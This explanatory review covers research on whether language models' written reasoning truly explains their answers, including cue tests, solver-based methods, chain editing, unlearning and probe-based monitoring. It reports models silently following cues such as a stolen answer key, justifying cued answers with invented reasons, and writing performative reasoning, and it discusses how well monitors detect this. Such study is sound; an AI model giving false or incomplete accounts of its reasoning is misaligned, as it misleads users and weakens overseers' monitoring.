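Random guessing would give 33% accuracy. Most models learned little after the first round, and telling them to reason step by step didn't help much. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* suggests that untrained models often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everybody wants the cheapest flight.

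The last two Gemma rows show the effect of further training. "Bayesian teaching" means training a model to copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, many of which are wrong in the early rounds. It worked better than training on the correct answers. A likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences that nobody could know yet, while the Assistant's guess is the one the evidence supports. The skill also transferred to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy at recommending hotels, which it had not been trained on, rose from 37% to 66% after Bayesian teaching and to 53% after training on correct answers.

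Bayesian teaching improves a model's recommendations, but it doesn't teach the model to explain them. To find out what the models could put into words, Qiu and colleagues had the customer ask them to rate, for example, how much she cared about price on a scale from 1 to 5. They then calculated which flight the ratings implied. These choices were generally more accurate than the models' direct recommendations. This is a good sign for the stated beliefs, but it also means the direct recommendations didn't always follow from them, so a customer who took the ratings as the reason for her recommendation would sometimes have been wrong.

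*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for these beliefs inside the trained Gemma models. The version trained on the Assistant's guesses (the Bayesian version) made the same choice as the Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers could recover an approximation of the Assistant's probabilities from the model's internal state, and this worked better for the Bayesian version. Transferring its beliefs into the other version improved that version's choices, but not to the Bayesian version's level, so the beliefs only partly determine the choice.

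These are small models from 2024, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether the method would help larger ones or models trained to reason in writing.

### Letting a solver produce the answer

If a program calculates the answer, researchers don't have to guess how the calculation went. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model translate each question into a mixture of English comments and computer code. A solver, such as a Python interpreter, then ran the code to produce the answer. For a question about three cars in a car park and two more arriving, the comments divide the problem into smaller questions and the code adds 3 and 2.

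The code is faithful by construction, because the solver computes the answer only by running it. No test of an ordinary chain of thought can give as strong a guarantee. With Codex, a model for writing code, the method was also more accurate than ordinary chains of thought on nine of ten sets of problems in arithmetic, planning, family relationships and general knowledge.

The guarantee covers the solver's calculation but not the translation of the question into code, so it is narrower than the method's name suggests. In one example, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The language model supplies the densities of a pear and of water, and the solver only compares them. If the model got the pear's density wrong, the solver would faithfully derive a wrong answer, and the code would not show where the figure came from. Lyu and colleagues don't claim that their method explains the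 translation, and the University of Pennsylvania's project page, *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, lists explaining it as a remaining challenge.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the comments, since the main experiments did not force them to agree with the code. In the clinic example, the model could write the comment "1% of visitors carry the infection" above a line of code that sets the prior to 10%. The solver would ignore the comment and return 69%. A patient who read only the English would think that 69% followed from a prior of 1%, when the right answer for that prior is 17%.

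*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems and calls its reasoning faithful as long as the model formulates the problem correctly, meaning that the code matches the question. The code is a true record of the calculation even when it answers the wrong question, so a reader has to check separately whether it matches the question.

### From a written problem to a Bayesian network

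Translation is harder when a problem involves uncertainty. Each problem in BLInD, a test set from *Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (2024), includes a question, a short text that gives the probabilities of some abstract events, the matching Bayesian network, and the calculated answer. If a model builds its own network, researchers can compare it with BLInD's to tell whether a wrong answer came from the translation or the arithmetic.

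BLInD's texts come from templates and state every probability as a number. *QUITE* (2024) uses more varied language about realistic situations and includes verbal expressions of uncertainty. A model translating these texts can copy "80%", but it must judge what number to use for "usually", which is the reverse of QIQ's problem. The solver then treats that number as exact.

A single error in translating the problem can make the result wrong even though every step the solver shows is correct. For example, if the model overlooks the sentence about how common the infection is and enters a prior of 50%, the solver returns 95% instead of 17%. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small translation errors can severely affect the results of such systems, and that information lost in translation can make a problem unsolvable. Translating the problem several times and taking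 the most common answer helps with random errors, but not if the model misreads the text in the same way every time.

Another remedy is to give the language model less to do. In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), the model only rewrites the text to remove ambiguities. A fixed grammar then converts the rewritten text into logical statements, and a separate program draws conclusions from them by message passing. Mistakes in the conversion are easier to find because the grammar's rules are explicit. However, the answer can still depend on how the model resolves an ambiguity.

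*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) combines a solver with further training. For each situation, a language model identifies the hidden factors and the observations, then writes a program that describes how they relate. Running the program gives the posterior probabilities, and training on these brings a model's own probabilities closer to the program's. As with Bayesian teaching, the trained model answers without running a program, so there is no code to show the reader. The training also treats the program's results as correct, even though a language model chose the program's assumptions.

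### BIRD: a network built from a model's opinions

BIRD, which Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, introduced, is for practical decisions where nobody has supplied any probabilities. In their main example, a planner has to decide whether to build a charging station for electric cars at a particular location. BIRD works in four steps:

1. A language model describes situations that would favour or oppose building a station, and summarizes them as a list of factors, such as how accessible the location is. BIRD drops any factor that makes no difference, such as the colour of the vehicles.
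2. The model rates 128 random combinations of the factors on a seven-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". BIRD converts the ratings to numbers, so that "likely" becomes 80% and "very likely" 100%.
3. BIRD finds a probability for each factor that makes a fixed formula match these ratings as closely as possible.
4. For a new location, the language model decides which factors the description settles. BIRD averages over the others and calculates the result.

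The formula in step 3 combines the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on that the separate factors give:

combined probability = (p₁ × p₂ × …) ÷ [(p₁ × p₂ × …) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …]

If two factors each give 75%, the result is 0.5625 ÷ (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 90%. This is Bayes' rule with a prior of 50% and two independent pieces of evidence that each triple the odds. With a prior of 10%, the same evidence would give 50%.

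BIRD always assumes a 50% prior, though most locations are presumably unsuitable for a charging station. The fitting in step 3 can partly correct for this by lowering the factors' probabilities if the model rates most combinations as unlikely. But each factor's number then reflects both the strength of the evidence and the rarity of suitable locations, and a reader can't separate the two. BIRD also assumes independence, so it would count a busy road and a nearby shopping centre as separate reasons, even though both may indicate heavy traffic.

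Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgements in 30% more cases than probabilities that language models stated directly. They also show that when OpenAI's o1 model was asked about four locations, it twice gave two locations the same probability, while BIRD gave them different ones. Agreement with people's judgements is a reasonable test for decisions that have no known right answer, but it doesn't show that the probabilities are accurate.

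BIRD's result is a better explanation than a bare 80% from a language model, because a planner can see the factors, recalculate the answer, and find out how it would change if the location were less accessible. But the only explanation for why accessibility counts for so much is that a language model rated certain combinations of factors as "likely".

### Putting the result back into words

A solver's output is often hard to read, so a person or program has to put it into English. One option is to use templates, as factor arguments do. Logic-LM can use either fixed rules or a language model. A language model writes more fluently and can answer follow-up questions, but the solver's guarantee doesn't cover the model's explanation.

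Suppose the solver returns a 17% probability of infection for the patient at the clinic, and a language model's explanation to her reads, "The test is strong evidence of infection, so you are probably infected." The claim about the evidence is true, but the conclusion is false. A program could easily catch a wrong figure by comparing it with the solver's output. It would be harder to catch an invented reason, such as that the test is less reliable at her age, or the omission of a relevant fact, such as the low prior.

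*NEURON* (2026) tests language models on a related task: turning a medical prediction model's SHAP scores (each input's share of the credit) into a written account for clinicians. On measures designed to reflect human judgement, the written accounts scored 0.81 overall, against 0.56 for the SHAP scores alone. The gap was widest on how well they made sense of the prediction (0.79 against 0.27). The accounts covered 94% of the total SHAP credit.

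An account with high coverage includes most of the important factors, but it may still give some of them the wrong direction or strength. This would matter even more for a Bayesian network, where the explanation also has to describe how the findings interact. For example, the factor argument about bronchitis covered both findings but made the abnormal X-ray look like evidence against the disease. A proper test would compare every stated inference with the network.

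*ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a safer way to divide the work, in a system that weighs arguments rather than probabilities. A conventional program works out which conclusions stand, and templates write the explanation. The language model answers questions in a separate chat, so users can tell which text came from it. It can also translate a new fact or rule from plain English into a formal statement, but the system shows the user the exact statement before applying it. The same arrangement could work for a Bayesian network. Templates would present the numbers and inferences, and a language model would answer follow-up questions. Showing the formal statement would guard against mistranslation only for users who can tell whether it means what they intended, which is easier for an engineer than for a patient.

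## Tests that change the question and see whether the written reasoning mentions it

Most people use language models without a solver, so their only account of how a model reached its answer is the model's chain of thought. They can ask for one by telling the model to think step by step. Developers also train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before every answer. A model asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 might write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, so the perimeter is 30.

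A model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, and writing a chain of thought lets it use intermediate results later. But it doesn't have to use every step it writes, or write down everything that affects its answer. To look for missing influences, researchers add a cue to the question that can change the model's answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

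### Counting the answers that a cue changes

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question with four options. She then asks it again, but adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong. These invented results for 100 questions show how to calculate how often the model acknowledges the cue:

| What the model did | Questions | Chains of thought that mention the cue |
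|---|---|---|
| Chose the cued option both times | 10 | 4 |
| Chose the same other option both times | 48 | 35 |
| Switched to an option that wasn't the cued one | 12 | 5 |
| Switched to the cued option | 30 | 12 |

The rate uses only the last row, so it is 12 out of 30, or 40%. Counting mentions across all 100 questions would give 56%, but most of those mentions come from cases where the model brought up the professor's opinion and didn't follow it. In the second row, failing to mention the cue isn't a fault, because the cue didn't change the answer. In the first row, the cue may have made the model more confident, but the test can't detect that.

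The 40% may still be too low, because models sometimes switch answers by chance. The 12 switches in the third row went to two options, or about six each. If six of the switches to the cued option also happened by chance, and none of those six chains mentioned the cue, then 12 of the remaining 24 chains mentioned it, and the true rate is 50%.

Models often switch answers by chance. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without a cue. It got 52 wrong the first time, and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included a cue to the right answer, the test would have counted all 16 switches as effects of the cue. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has corrected for this by assuming that a guess is equally likely to land on any option, but METR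 points out that a model may first rule out one or two options and then guess among the rest.

### From worked examples to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, the prompt began with worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern, and when it led to a wrong option, they gave reasons for that option.

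The logic of the experiment, as the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, is that if a question affected the answer only through the chain of thought, similar chains should lead to similar answers. Turpin and colleagues compared cases in which no chain mentioned the cue, and the answers still shifted with it. This holds the chains only roughly constant, because they argued for different options, so the cue could have worked partly by changing the argument.

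Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in about 25% of the cases that counted and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. He used 498 questions on academic subjects and six kinds of cue. Five were text: the professor's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, an answer in the question's metadata, the answer a grading program would mark correct, and an answer from a stolen key. The sixth, a change in the order of the options, seldom changed an answer. With the five text cues, the models switched to the cued option 10,276 times.

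The acknowledgement rate varied from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference. QwQ and OLMo-3.1, which each have 32 billion weights, scored 56% and 81%. The kind of cue mattered more. Models acknowledged the stolen key in 79% of cases but their own earlier answer in only 36%. Young suggests that training may have taught the models to flag ethical violations.

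DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 75%, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young's cues were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and a different judge decided what counted as an acknowledgement. His definition of a changed answer includes answers that switched by chance, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

### Omissions and false statements

Reasoning models produce two texts, the chain of thought and the final answer, and many users read only the second. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both for words connected with the cue, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it:

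| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Much of the apparent concealment in the second row has a more ordinary explanation. The models were told to select exactly one option, and those with the largest gaps mostly answered with a single letter. On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned that the answer was A, noted that the answer key had C, chose to follow the key, and answered "C". That answer left out all of the reasoning, including the cue. The search also counted words such as "source", "consistent" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in a chain of thought thousands of words long than in a short answer.

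In a rarer and worse pattern, the final answer supports the cued option with an argument that doesn't appear in the chain of thought. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought favoured option B because high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth. The model then followed the cue to option D and justified it in the final answer on the grounds that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer mineral deposits on a catheter. A user would take this argument for the reason the model chose D.

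An omission leaves out something that affected the answer, though the rest of the text may be true, while a false statement gives a reason that played no part in the answer. The basic cue test counts both as a failure to acknowledge the cue. It can also count a false statement as a success, if the text mentions the professor but wrongly claims that the model reached the same answer independently.

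### Who decides what counts as a mention

Nobody can read 10,000 chains of thought by hand, so researchers use a program or another language model to classify them. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied several classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. One searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" and passed any text without them to a panel of three language models. It found acknowledgements in 82.6% of cases. A single model, Claude Sonnet 4, found them in 69.7%. The gap depended heavily on the cue:

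| Cue | Phrases and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in the metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer the grading program expected | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

(A search for phrases alone gave 74.4% overall. This figure is doubtful, because the paper's results for the separate cues imply about 82%.)

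For the professor's opinion, the phrase search and panel counted 883 cases as acknowledgements that Claude did not, and Claude counted two that they did not. Typically, the text mentioned the professor's answer, worked through the question, and then stated that it had reached the same option. The phrase search looks for a mention of the cue, whereas Claude had to decide whether the model gave the cue as a reason for its answer. Young considers both readings defensible, but Claude's seems better here. The test includes only answers that changed when the cue appeared, so apart from chance switches, a claim to have reached the professor's answer independently is false.

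The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models, at 98.9%, with the phrases and panel as the classifier, but seventh, at 68.3%, with Claude. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies use the same cues.

Young had no human judgements to compare the classifiers with. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) compared their judge, a small open-weight model, with human annotations. The two agreed 80% of the time, but only 36% of the texts that the judge marked as mentioning the cue did so, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. These figures are consistent with about 16 texts in every 100 mentioning the cue. The judge would then mark 14 texts, five of them correctly, and miss 11. A judge that answered "no" every time would agree with the human annotations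 in 84% of cases.

### Comparing each piece of evidence with what the explanation cites

Matton and colleagues' *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes facts already in a question, whereas a cue test adds one artificial influence and checks for one kind of failure. Changing the facts is closer to checking the weight of each piece of evidence in a Bayesian explanation. The paper gives every fact two scores. The first is its causal effect, or how much the model's answers change when the fact changes. The second is its "explanation-implied effect", the probability that the model's explanations for the original and altered questions present the fact as having influenced the answer. The explanations are faithful to the extent that the two sets of scores agree.

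Suppose researchers ask a model many times whether a patient at the clinic is infected, changing one detail at a time. The results (again invented) might be:

| Change to the question | Fall in "infected" answers | Explanations that cite the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test becomes negative | 70 points | 95% |
| Fever becomes no fever | 2 points | 80% |
| Poor neighbourhood becomes a rich one | 25 points | 0% |

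The explanations are right about the test. They omit the neighbourhood, which had a large effect, and a cue test could also have found this omission. They also cite the fever, which hardly mattered. A cue test would have missed this because it doesn't check whether the reasons in the text made any difference. The method also works when the frequency of the model's answers changes but its preferred answer stays the same.

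The second score measures whether an explanation cites a detail as an influence, not how much weight the explanation gives that detail. An explanation that describes the fever as weak evidence would count the same as one that describes it as decisive. When explanations include numbers, researchers could also check the weight. Suppose a model writes that a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 20, but adding the positive result to the question moves the model's stated probability from 1% to 50%. That change multiplies the odds by 99, so the result affected the model's answer much more than the stated likelihood ratio implies.

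This method changes one item at a time, so it can undervalue overlapping evidence, as the incremental method for Bayesian networks can. For example, an explanation that correctly cites both nurses' reports of the same test strip could look unfaithful.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer. For it to be faithful, they say, its steps must be sound, the answer must depend on those steps, and the text must disclose all the relevant causes. Requiring sound steps is stricter than the usual definition of faithfulness, because a model that reasoned badly and reported its reasoning accurately would fail. They apply the disclosure requirement less strictly, and don't expect the text to match the computation one to one.

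Cue tests show failures of the third condition, but some chains of thought also visibly fail the second. For example, a model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16, when it should be 13, and then use 13 in the next step without correcting itself, so the answer can't have come from the steps as written. Barez and colleagues suspect that the cause is the design of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can work towards an answer by several routes at once, and a single line of text can describe at most one of them.

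They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine. They still consider the text useful for communication, and discuss the view that it can help without being faithful. A doctor can check a textbook argument for a diagnosis even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case, but she can't tell from the argument that the model will fail on patients who merely resemble the earlier case.

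Zaman and Srivastava reply that cue tests don't distinguish an unfaithful text from an incomplete one. A chain of thought that leaves out the professor may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly. In their own cue tests on three small models, at least 80% of the texts failed. Many of these, and more than half in some models, passed other tests of faithfulness, which involve deleting the text or making the model unlearn one of its steps.

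Zaman and Srivastava also measured how often at least one of several attempts would mention the cue. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the chance over 16 attempts was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. More attempts hardly raised the chance for cues in the metadata or in the layout of the examples. They take the rise as a sign that the texts were incomplete, and the differences between cues as evidence that whether a text mentions a cue is not just luck.

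This is the weakest part of their case. The chance of at least one mention can only go up with more attempts, and a user normally sees only one text. Over 16 attempts, a model that mentioned the cue in 13% of its texts would have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once, while a model that mentioned it in 0.1% would have only a 1.6% chance. Different starting rates could therefore produce both patterns.

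The experiment also doesn't show that Zaman and Srivastava are right to suggest the models ran out of space, because it gave the models more attempts rather than longer ones. The other evidence on length is mixed. Young notes that in Anthropic's study, the chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. But Barez and colleagues cite a study in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

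Splitting the cue's effect in two gives a better argument. Suppose a model sees the original question and the chain of thought it wrote for that question, and gives the cued option a probability of 10%. Adding the cue to the question but keeping the old chain raises this to 35%, a direct effect of 25 points. Keeping the original question but swapping in the chain the model wrote after seeing the cue raises the probability from 10% to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. When the cue was the professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor.

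The written case for the cued option therefore influenced the model's answer and wasn't just added after the model had decided. But readers still can't learn from it that the model started arguing for C because of a professor. Barez and colleagues allow for this, since they distinguish a text that affects the answer from one that reports everything relevant.

In its reply, METR asks the more practical question of whether the text contains enough information to monitor models, even if it leaves things out. Its researchers used mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the cue. Some of the 131 cues stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out. One was an email exchange that contained a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta and an instruction to add 4 to its solution, 11, to get the answer.

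The models often left out the cue when it was easy, but almost always showed the work when they couldn't work it out without writing. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the cue. This is strong evidence that a model has to write down reasoning that it can't do otherwise, but not that it gives an honest account of where the reasoning came from. Under METR's relaxed definition, a text that works through the cue's arithmetic counts as faithful even if it says the numbers came from a dream.

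METR also gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem and the chain of thought, but not the cue, and had it judge whether the model being tested had used one. It flagged 99.3% of the runs that used a cue and 3.8% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about 26. If only 1% of runs used a cue, a flagged run would still have just a 21% chance of being one of them. The test was also fairly artificial. The prompts pushed the models to use the cues, and the runs without cues involved easier problems, which may have helped o3 tell them apart.

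METR accepts that a chain of thought may not reveal simple influences, such as an applicant's ethnicity when a model reviews a CV. This matters for written probabilities because a model can change its prior without writing down why. Suppose it reads that a professor suspects an infection and starts with a prior of 10% instead of the clinic's 1%. Its chain of thought could then show a correct calculation that gives 69% instead of 17%, without mentioning the professor.

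## Tests that edit the written reasoning or read the model's internal state

Cue tests look for influences missing from a chain of thought, but they don't show whether the written steps affect the answer. A model could reach a figure some other way and then write a correct derivation of it. To test for this, researchers edit the text and have the model answer again, remove the information in a step from the model, or read the model's internal state as it writes.

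### Four ways to edit a chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested four edits. Suppose a model answers the question about a positive test at the clinic like this:

1. Of 10,000 visitors, 100 are carriers, and 80 of them test positive.
2. Of the other 9,900 visitors, 396 test positive.
3. So 80 of the 476 people who test positive are carriers.
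4. That is 17%.

The researchers would then give the model the same question with an edited chain:

| Edit | What the model sees | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain short | Step 1 only | If the answer is still 17%, the model didn't need to write the other steps |
| Insert an error | Step 2 says 99 instead of 396, and the model writes the rest | If the answer becomes 45%, the model is using step 2 |
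| Paraphrase | The same steps in different words | If accuracy falls, the exact wording carried information that readers couldn't see |
| Replace with filler | Rows of dots | If accuracy is better than with no chain, the model benefits from extra computation that the text doesn't describe |

Lanham and colleagues tried these edits on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Paraphrasing hardly changed the model's accuracy, and filler didn't improve it. So neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computation alone explained why writing out its reasoning helped this model.

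The effects of the other two edits depended heavily on the questions. The first two columns of figures give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the chain or inserted an error:

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by an error | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 44% | 52% | 28% | 43% |
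| Logic problems | 26% | 31% | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a text | 12% | 23% | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 2% | 7% | 96% | 96% |

The model needed and used its chain of thought on the algebra problems, but could answer the easy science questions without one. The logic problems show that a chain of thought can affect many answers without making them much more accurate.

Reliance on the chain also varied with model size. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-weight model did. Larger models also relied less on their chains for addition problems, especially easy ones. The chains averaged four sentences. Models have improved a lot since 2023 and now often write far longer chains, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the results show that a model's reliance on its chain depends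 on how hard the question is for that model.

A written chain of reasoning can be a true account even if cutting it leaves the answer unchanged. A model might do the clinic calculation internally while reading the question, then write down the same calculation. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning a model writes after reaching its conclusion can be faithful, and that reasoning which changes the answer can be unfaithful.

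One of their own examples shows how a text can affect the answer without fully explaining it. The model had to find 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options. It then wrote that the answer was "therefore" 4.67%, although 7.2% was also an option and is closer to 6%. The error clearly influenced the answer, but the chain didn't explain how the model got from 6% to 4.67%.

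Edited chains are also unusual input. A model that corrects an inserted error will seem to have ignored its chain. Another model may follow the error only because it appears in what looks like its own work, even if it would normally have reached the answer without that step.

### Making a model unlearn a step

Deleting a sentence from the text doesn't delete the knowledge behind it. If a chain includes the fact that metals conduct heat, a model can lose the sentence and still know the fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore removed the information from the model itself:

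1. The model writes a chain of thought, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. They train the model to find one of these sentences less probable, changing only the weights in each layer that are thought to store facts.
3. They ask the altered model the original question and have it answer without writing a chain.
4. They start again from the original model for the next sentence.

If unlearning any one sentence changes the answer, the method counts the chain as faithful. The researchers also checked that unlearning hadn't damaged the model more generally. The altered models gave the same answers as before to about 95% or more of a sample of other questions, and their scores on a test of general knowledge fell by at most 0.3 points.

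Across 16 combinations of four small models and four question sets, unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of reasoning chains, while inserting errors into the text changed it for 16% to 65%. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of the combinations, so text edits may miss some steps that matter.

A changed answer after this training is better evidence of faithfulness than one after a text edit, because the model is never given an unnatural chain of reasoning. An unchanged answer is still hard to interpret, because the training may have failed to remove the information or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as lower bounds on faithfulness.

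They also found that the more the training reduced a sentence's probability, the more often answers changed, with a correlation of 0.935. They take this as a sign that the chains were generally faithful. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because more forceful training could also disturb the model's knowledge of related facts that were not in the chain.

The method tests only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought, which excludes problems it can solve only by writing out its reasoning. Tutek and colleagues also chose factual questions because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. In the clinic example, the question supplies the 4% false positive rate, so unlearning facts stored in the model could not remove it.

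In a separate test, people rated how well individual steps supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning the same steps. The correlation rose to 0.27 after the researchers excluded steps whose unlearning made the original answer more probable. So a reader who picked out the most convincing step in a chain would have learned little about which step mattered most to the model.

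### Following the probability of the answer

Instead of asking whether each step matters, researchers can measure how probable the final answer is after each one. In this invented example, a model reads a description of a patient and concludes that she is infected:

| Step in the text | Probability of "infected" after the step | Change (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She has a fever, which has many causes. | 50% | |
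| 2. Her test is positive. | 93% | +11.2 |
| 3. One of her relatives is ill. | 94% | +0.7 |
| 4. Her rash is the decisive sign, so she is infected. | 95% | +0.8 |

The text presents the fourth step as decisive, but almost all of the increase came at the second step. If the measurements are right, the text falsely implies that the question was still open when the model got to the rash.

The rash may still have mattered, because the model had read about it in the question before writing anything, and it may already have contributed to the 93%. The curve shows when the model became confident, but not why. To test the written claim about the rash, the researchers would have to remove the rash from the question. If the final probability fell only from 95% to 94%, the claim would be wrong. If it fell to 40%, the rash would have mattered a great deal, even though the model mentioned it last.

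### Reasoning theater

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked answers through the chains of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used three methods:

- **Forced answers.** They stopped the model partway through its chain and made it choose an option.
- **A probe.** They trained a small classifier to predict the model's final answer from its internal state.
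- **A monitor.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it had settled on, if any.

If the first two methods can identify the final answer long before the monitor can, the text doesn't show how confident the model already is. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative".

They compared exam questions that mostly require recall (MMLU-Redux) with graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). The figures below show the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy changed as the chain went on. Zero means both rose at the same rate.

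| | Mostly recall | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.44 | 0.23 |

On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor was less accurate at first and improved later. On the science questions, all three improved gradually. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that models rely more on their chains of thought when a question is hard for them, though the contrast is much clearer for DeepSeek than for GPT-OSS. A score near zero doesn't rule out a gap, because a method that was more accurate than the monitor by the same amount throughout would also score zero. On the science questions, the probe and forced answers did remain somewhat more accurate than the monitor.

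In one example, DeepSeek was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave a probability of more than 90% to DeepSeek's eventual answer before the written reasoning began. DeepSeek still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first favoured an answer that was right only for an older version. At the 38th step of the reasoning, DeepSeek noted the difference between versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

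Much of the text on easy questions was unnecessary for accuracy. On the recall questions, the researchers stopped DeepSeek as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and used the probe's answer. This kept 97% of the original performance and cut the text by 68%.

Unnecessary text can still be honest, however. The researchers told the monitor to name an answer only if the text had committed to one. If the model was confident from the beginning, a chain that fairly reviewed the reasons for each option before stating a conclusion would therefore look performative, even though those might be the reasons the model had used. But "I need to recall the term" describes the model's own state, and the probe suggests that the description is wrong.

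Phrases such as "wait" are only a modest sign of real doubt. According to the paper's abstract, changes of direction appear "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The detailed results for DeepSeek on the recall questions show a weaker link than that suggests. When the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout, the monitor found 2.0 such changes per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in other chains. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, or 3.5 decibans. The researchers also found no consistent pattern in whether the text or the probe changed direction first.

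A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. The model's internal state could contain all the facts needed for an answer before the model has combined them, and the probe, as a trained classifier, might do the combining. Forced answers are a useful check because they come from the model itself. For the two large models on recall questions, forced answers also indicated that the answer was available early. In smaller versions of DeepSeek, forced answers lagged behind the probe. Either the probe was reading information that these models could not yet use, or the sudden interruption made them answer badly.

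### Do later steps matter less?

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, claim that the influence of the steps follows a regular pattern along the chain. They inserted an error at one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much less confident the model became. Their measure of confidence is the margin between the model's internal score for the right answer and its score for the best alternative:

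loss of confidence = (margin with the correct chain − margin with the error) ÷ size of the margin with the correct chain × 100

A loss of 100 means that the margin disappeared, and a negative loss means that the error made the model *more* confident in the right answer. The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 100 examples of each task. Each cell of the table gives the average loss, followed by the step at which an error had the largest effect:

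| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (8 steps) | 96.7, step 6 | 96.1, step 5 | 61.5, step 6 |
| Logic with made-up words (16 steps) | 20.6, step 16 | 84.3, step 16 | −52.5, step 11 |
| Matching brackets (12 steps) | 3.0, step 11 | 9.5, step 11 | 12.5, step 9 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the influence of a step peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain, after which further steps have little effect or do harm. Their figures don't support such a regular pattern. The peaks range from 63% to 100%, and only three of the nine fall between 70% and 85%. Two come at the last step, so no steps remain over which influence could decay.

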